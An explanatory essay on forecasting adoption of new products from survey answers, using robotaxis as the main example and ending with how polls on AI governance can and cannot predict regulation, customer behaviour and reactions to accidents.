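A standard question asks how likely people are to buy a product within some number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". The forecaster multiplies the share of people who gave each answer by the fraction of them likely to follow through, then adds the results, so the forecast depends on the follow-through rates as much as on the survey. Suppose 10% of people say they will definitely try a robotaxi and 30% say they probably will. If three quarters of the first group, a quarter of the second and no one else follow through, 15% will try one. If the rates are 40% and 10% instead, 7% will.

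*Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* (Infosino, 1986) estimated purchase rates by comparing answers to a mail survey, sent a few weeks before a product's launch, with what people bought afterward. It treated each answer as a sign of how much the person would pay, so the results of a small market trial could support forecasts for other prices and other customer groups. How the company promoted and distributed the product also had a significant effect on sales.

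Most forecasters have no such trial and borrow follow-through rates from similar products. *Adjusting Stated Intention Measures to Predict Trial Purchase of New Products* (Jamieson and Bass, 1989) describes several sets of these rates. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the accuracy of borrowed rates depends on how much follow-through varies between similar products.

The share of planned purchases that people go on to make can vary a lot. Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, asked 620 people about 1,738 purchases they had planned to make within six months. After four months, they had made an estimated 28% to 37% of the planned purchases of flat-screen televisions, the least novel product, but only 13% to 19% of those of blogging services, the most novel. A product scored as novel, whatever its age, if buyers were unsure of its benefits, would have to change their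 habits, and could do new things with it.

That result is somewhat fragile, because when Alexander treated each of the 22 products as one data point, the effect of novelty was statistically significant only after accounting for price and how many people already owned the product. It is also unclear where a robotaxi would fall on this scale. Passengers may be unsure what the ride will be like, but anyone who already uses Uber can order a robotaxi without forming new habits.

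People also change their minds at different rates depending on what they first said. If 400 of 1,000 people plan to buy and half change their minds, while 10% of the other 600 buy after all, there will be 260 buyers. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures*, built a model that accounts for this difference. Armstrong and colleagues found that a method using it was at least as accurate as three alternatives in every data set they tried. Bemmaor also derived upper and lower bounds on the share of people who would buy, and actual purchases fell within them except in predictable cases, such as new products and business markets.

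Some people say yes without meaning it. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) models the reported intention as the higher of the person's true intention and an answer chosen for other reasons, such as wanting to be agreeable. In Marist's poll, up to 44% of adults may have said they were likely to try a robotaxi. If 20% of adults truly meant to try one, and everyone had a 30% chance of saying yes regardless, 44% would say yes (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20). The total would be the same if 30% meant it and everyone had a 20% chance of saying yes regardless.

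We can't tell from the 44% alone which is right. To forecast purchases from survey answers, Sun and Morwitz's model needs a calibration sample, a group whose answers and later purchases are both known. A robotaxi company about to open in Denver could use people in Phoenix whom it surveyed before they had ever ridden in one. The model can also account for changes after the survey, such as a 30% price cut, which will affect sales but can't have affected the answers.

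### From imagined choices to a market

In a choice experiment, people pick between described options, and researchers vary the price and other features so they can estimate how much each one matters. For *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021), Dubey, Sharma and colleagues asked 1,495 Nashville residents whether their next car would be a conventional one or a driverless one costing 20% to 50% more. Each scenario also gave the share of the respondent's friends and the share of city residents who already owned a driverless car.

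The researchers then simulated a population in which people buy cars and tell their friends about them. If the driverless car started at $40,000, got 5% cheaper each year and satisfied 90% of its buyers, it would have about 85% of the market in 30 years.

However, the lowest share of driverless-car owners in any scenario was 30%. Nobody said what they would do in a city with almost no driverless cars, which is the situation every early buyer faces. The forecast therefore relies on extrapolation for its first years, before ownership reaches 30%.

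Forecasters can reduce forecast errors by combining imagined choices with observed ones. They take the trade-offs from the experiment and the overall level of demand from the market. Suppose 40% of people in an experiment choose a robotaxi over an Uber at the same price, and a $2 discount raises this to 50%. In the market, only 10% of trips at equal prices go to the robotaxi. The discount raised the odds in the experiment from 2:3 to 1:1, or by half. Raising the market odds of 1:9 by half gives 1:6, so the discounted robotaxi would get about 14% of trips, compared with 50% in the experiment. This assumes that people respond to prices in an app as they do in an experiment. With market data at several prices, a forecaster can also estimate how much the two responses differ.

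The forecast so far covers only how many people would eventually ride, and a diffusion curve adds when they would start. In Frank Bass's 1969 version, the share of eventual users who start in a given year is (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*), where *F* is the share who have already started, *p* is the tendency to start unprompted, and *q* is the influence of existing users. The table assumes that 30% of adults will eventually ride, with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4. In the last column, the company has only enough cars for 3% of adults.

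| Year | Adults who would have started riding | Adults who could |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 3.0% |

By year 5, half of the demand would be unmet. The true figure would be slightly lower, because people who can't get a ride can't recommend the service.

### A Los Angeles example

A simple forecast of robotaxi use in Los Angeles County comes close to the actual figure. In the LABarometer survey, 28% of residents had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft, in the past year. In the Transportation Heartbeat of America, 24.7% of Americans said they would be comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle. If robotaxi users are the people in both groups, they should make up about 7% of residents (0.28 × 0.247). The actual share was 5%.

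The calculation depends on several doubtful assumptions. It applies a national level of comfort to a county where people see Waymos every day. It treats comfort and Uber use as independent, although young and educated people are more likely to be comfortable and to use Uber. If 40% of ride-hailing users were comfortable, the forecast would rise to 11%. It also assumes that Waymo serves the whole county, which it doesn't. If only half of those users could get a Waymo, the 11% would fall to 5.6%.

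The rule that every comfortable Uber customer has taken a robotaxi, and that nobody else has, is also wrong, because 28% of riders in the Heartbeat survey were not in the comfortable group. The survey measured comfort after many of the rides had happened, so this is not really a forecast.

With this many errors pushing in different directions, one close match proves little. The choice of question matters even more.

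| Measure of willingness | Share | Forecast for Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: extremely or very comfortable | 7% | 2% |
| LABarometer: robotaxis are safe from accidents | 9% | 3% |
| Pew: at least somewhat comfortable | 23% | 6% |
| Heartbeat: comfortable riding alone | 25% | 7% |
| YouGov: have ridden or would want to | 36% | 10% |
| Marist: may be likely to try one | 44% | 12% |

A forecaster who knew the answer could easily pick a question that produced it. Even the 7% is about 40% too high, a larger error than sampling would normally explain in a survey of 1,280 people. Pew's national figure of 5% for people who had ridden would have given the right answer without any information about fear. In a fairer test, forecasters would fix the question and the formula in advance, then apply them to ten cities before service began.

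### How past forecasts did

*Forecasting Americans' Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Bansal and Kockelman) used a 2015 survey of 2,167 Americans to simulate which cars households would buy until 2045. A household buying a new car added full self-driving if it was willing to pay more than the price, which started at $40,000 and fell by 5% or 10% a year.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
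|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Kockelman | Full self-driving in 5.2% to 19.4% of private vehicles by 2025 | Practically none |
| Bansal and Kockelman | 24.8% to 87.2% by 2045 | Too early to say |
| Dubey and colleagues | About 85% market share in 30 years, in one scenario | Too early to say |
| Public, in AAA's 2019 survey | 55% expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029 | Almost certain to fail |
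| Lyft's president, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Failed |
| Baidu executive, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Failed |

The last two come from Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* and show that people in the industry were no better at this than survey researchers.

Even Bansal and Kockelman's lowest figure for 2025 would have meant more than ten million fully self-driving cars. The simulation failed because it assumed people could buy full self-driving, which no company was selling. The survey answers probably weren't the problem. In 2015, 58% of respondents were scared of autonomous vehicles and 59% would pay nothing for full self-driving, so the forecast didn't depend on most people wanting it. At a price of about $24,000 in 2025, nearly all the buyers would have come from a small group of enthusiasts (7%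 of respondents would pay $26,000 or more).

The reluctant majority hardly affected the long-term forecast either. In one pair of scenarios, replacing every answer of "nothing" with a small positive amount raised the share of self-driving vehicles in 2045 only from 43.0% to 43.8%. The researchers' assumptions about prices and future growth in willingness to pay produced most of the forecast's range, from 24.8% to 87.2%.

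Assumptions about the law can matter just as much. Bansal and Kockelman expected regulators to require new cars to communicate with each other from 2020. This assumption raised their forecast for the share of the fleet with this technology in 2025 from 35% to 88%, but the rule never took effect. They also left shared driverless cars for later research, although these arrived and the privately owned ones they forecast did not.

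The public's own forecast looks just as bad. In a 2019 AAA survey of 1,008 Americans, reported by Insurance Journal, 71% feared self-driving cars and 55% expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029. At least 26% must have done both, so fear didn't stop people from expecting the technology soon. Americans have more than 250 million cars and light trucks and buy roughly 16 million new ones a year. Even if every vehicle sold from 2027 to 2029 could drive itself, they would make up less than a fifth of the total.

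Driver assistance could make the forecast look better than it is. Some Tesla owners use the company's Full Self-Driving, which is still only driver assistance, for 95% of their trips (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). Tesla hopes to deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026, but buyers would not be able to use it (Dow, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, 2026).

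### Polls in AI governance

Groups that want stricter control of AI often cite polls. The AI Policy Institute reported in 2023 that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey in 2025 in which 64% of adults said superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe. Zhang and Dafoe's academic report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) also used polling, and found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed.

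Forecasters and policymakers have good reason to be careful with such numbers. Bishop and colleagues' *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980) found that about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Questions about superintelligence may draw similar answers, since many people have never thought about it. People can also support a policy without caring much about it. Elsey and Moss's *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) found more support than opposition for a pause in AI research, but few respondents thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, and many more chose nuclear war.

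Even if a poll measured opinion perfectly, someone using it to predict how risky AI will be would still need to assume something about what distrustful people will do.

#### That public distrust will slow deployment

Robotaxis and chatbots both spread quickly while most people were uneasy about them, so distrust alone doesn't seem to slow deployment much. It is more likely to slow deployment through legal restrictions, usually when organized groups such as drivers' unions also push for them.

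A forecaster who expected Europeans' unease about genetically modified crops to fade soon would have been wrong for years. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and shoppers' distrust led many supermarkets to remove them from their own-brand products. But American farmers kept planting them, and by 2004 most American soybeans were genetically modified.

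For AI, a slowdown in one market may not help much if the main danger comes from systems built elsewhere. A company can also use a powerful system for its own research without any customers accepting it. Forecasters should ask whether anyone would organize a restriction, whether it would pass, and whether it would cover the most dangerous uses. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the previous step happens, the chance of an effective restriction is 6%, even if 72% of the public wants one.

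#### That customers will punish unsafe developers

The Cruise collision of 2023 can't show whether riders would have abandoned an unsafe company, because California's regulator and Cruise ended the service before riders had much chance to leave.

Customers can punish a developer only if they know which one is less safe, have an alternative, and care enough to switch. Shoppers who distrusted genetically modified food could easily buy ordinary food instead. AI users can't easily tell which company tests its models more carefully, and the harm may fall on people who aren't customers.

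This assumption is more plausible for business customers. A bank that buys an AI system may have its lawyers and security staff examine it, and could be sued if the system leaks data. Losing one large client might also hurt a developer more than losing thousands of individual customers. Public polls provide little information about such clients, and purchase intentions are also hard to use, since business markets and new products are the two exceptions to Bemmaor's bounds. Contract renewals and the safety terms in contracts would be better evidence. But even careful clients mostly protect themselves, so they may not object to a risk that falls on everyone.

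#### That a visible accident will change behavior

Accidents change what people tell pollsters, and attacks such as those of September 11 have changed how people travel. No robotaxi accident has been nearly as deadly, so the lack of a visible reaction from riders so far is weak evidence of how they would react to a much worse event. Bansal and Kockelman's warning that a cyberattack causing many deaths could set adoption back by years may still prove right.

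Regulators and companies have reacted to robotaxi accidents much more clearly than riders have. Even an unlikely shutdown can reduce expected ridership more than the loss of customers does. Suppose an accident is certain to drive away 7% of customers and has a one-in-six chance of leading a regulator to stop the service. The possible shutdown then accounts for an expected loss of about 17% of rides, more than twice the loss from customers leaving.

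An AI forecast should predict the responses of lawmakers, users and developers separately. A serious accident might lead to a new law while people keep using chatbots as before, or it might frighten users for a month without changing any laws. It might also make developers more careful without affecting laws or users. The prediction that "society will wake up after a warning shot" combines all three responses, and a poll taken the week after an accident can't test most of it.

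### What polls can legitimately inform

Surveys remain useful for learning what people want. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi hasn't agreed to take part in anything, and ridership data don't show whether that person minds. Surveys are one of the few ways to find out. Majority support in a survey doesn't amount to consent from everyone affected, since the risk may fall mainly on a minority, but the responses can show who objects and to what.

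These surveys can also help policymakers set priorities. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate the importance of 13 problems in governing AI, and privacy, surveillance, fake content online and cyberattacks came out near the top. These aren't necessarily the most dangerous problems, but a regulator who concentrates on something else should expect to explain why.

Surveys meant to help predict political conflict should ask about action as well as worry. For example, they could ask whether people have contacted an official about robotaxis or would vote against a politician who allowed them. Researchers could then check the answers against petitions, hearings and votes.

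High use of a technology doesn't show that people approve of it. Suppose 1,000 people can each use a service that gives its user a $10 benefit but costs all 1,000 people 3 cents each. Each person gains by using it, whatever the others do. But if everyone uses it, each person gets $10 and loses $30 (1,000 × 3 cents). They could all sensibly use the service and still vote to ban it. Real cases are rarely this neat, but an AI company that cites its user numbers as proof of public support ignores this possibility.

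### Designing better surveys

A survey meant to forecast behavior should ask about an act that someone can later check. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) conclude in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* that questions about probability are more useful than yes-or-no questions. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier evidence favoring an 11-point probability scale. Asking about probability also captures unplanned purchases. Few people plan to take a robotaxi in March, but many could say there is a 20% chance that they will.

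| To forecast | A better question | What to check later |
|---|---|---|
| First rides | "What is the chance, from 0 to 10, that you will take a Waymo in Los Angeles in the next three months?" | Ride receipts |
| Choice of service | "You need to get home tonight. A Waymo costs $20 and arrives in 6 minutes, and an Uber costs $17 and arrives in 3. Which would you take, or would you travel another way?" | Choices at similar prices |
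| Use of AI agents | "What is the chance that you will connect your main email account to an AI agent this month?" | Account permissions |
| Political action | "Would you sign a petition to ban robotaxis in this city?" Then offer one. | Signatures |

Pollsters should ask the same people the second question several times, with different prices and waiting times. The question lists the alternatives because fear of a robotaxi matters only in comparison with them. Pollsters should also ask whether robotaxis operate where respondents travel and how often respondents take taxis now.

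The best time for the first survey is shortly before a service opens, as in Infosino's study. Suppose a pollster interviews 2,000 adults inside a planned service area, of whom 500 are comfortable with robotaxis. If 8% of the comfortable people (40) and 4% of the others (60) ride within a year, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Interviewing the same people every few months would show whether their comfort rose before their first ride or after it.

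Waitlists would offer an even better test of exposure if a company let people in at random and surveyed both those it admitted and those still waiting. Everyone in both groups wanted to ride enough to sign up, so a later difference in comfort would probably come from having access to the cars.

Linked usage records would remove most memory errors, including confusion between robotaxis and driver assistance. Respondents would have to give permission, and nervous people might be more likely to refuse. Pollsters can check this by comparing the initial survey answers of people who give permission with those of people who refuse. They should also get permission to track some people without asking them about robotaxis, because answering questions about riding may lead people to ride. If the people they questioned ride more than those they didn't, the forecast for people who weren't surveyed should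 be lower.
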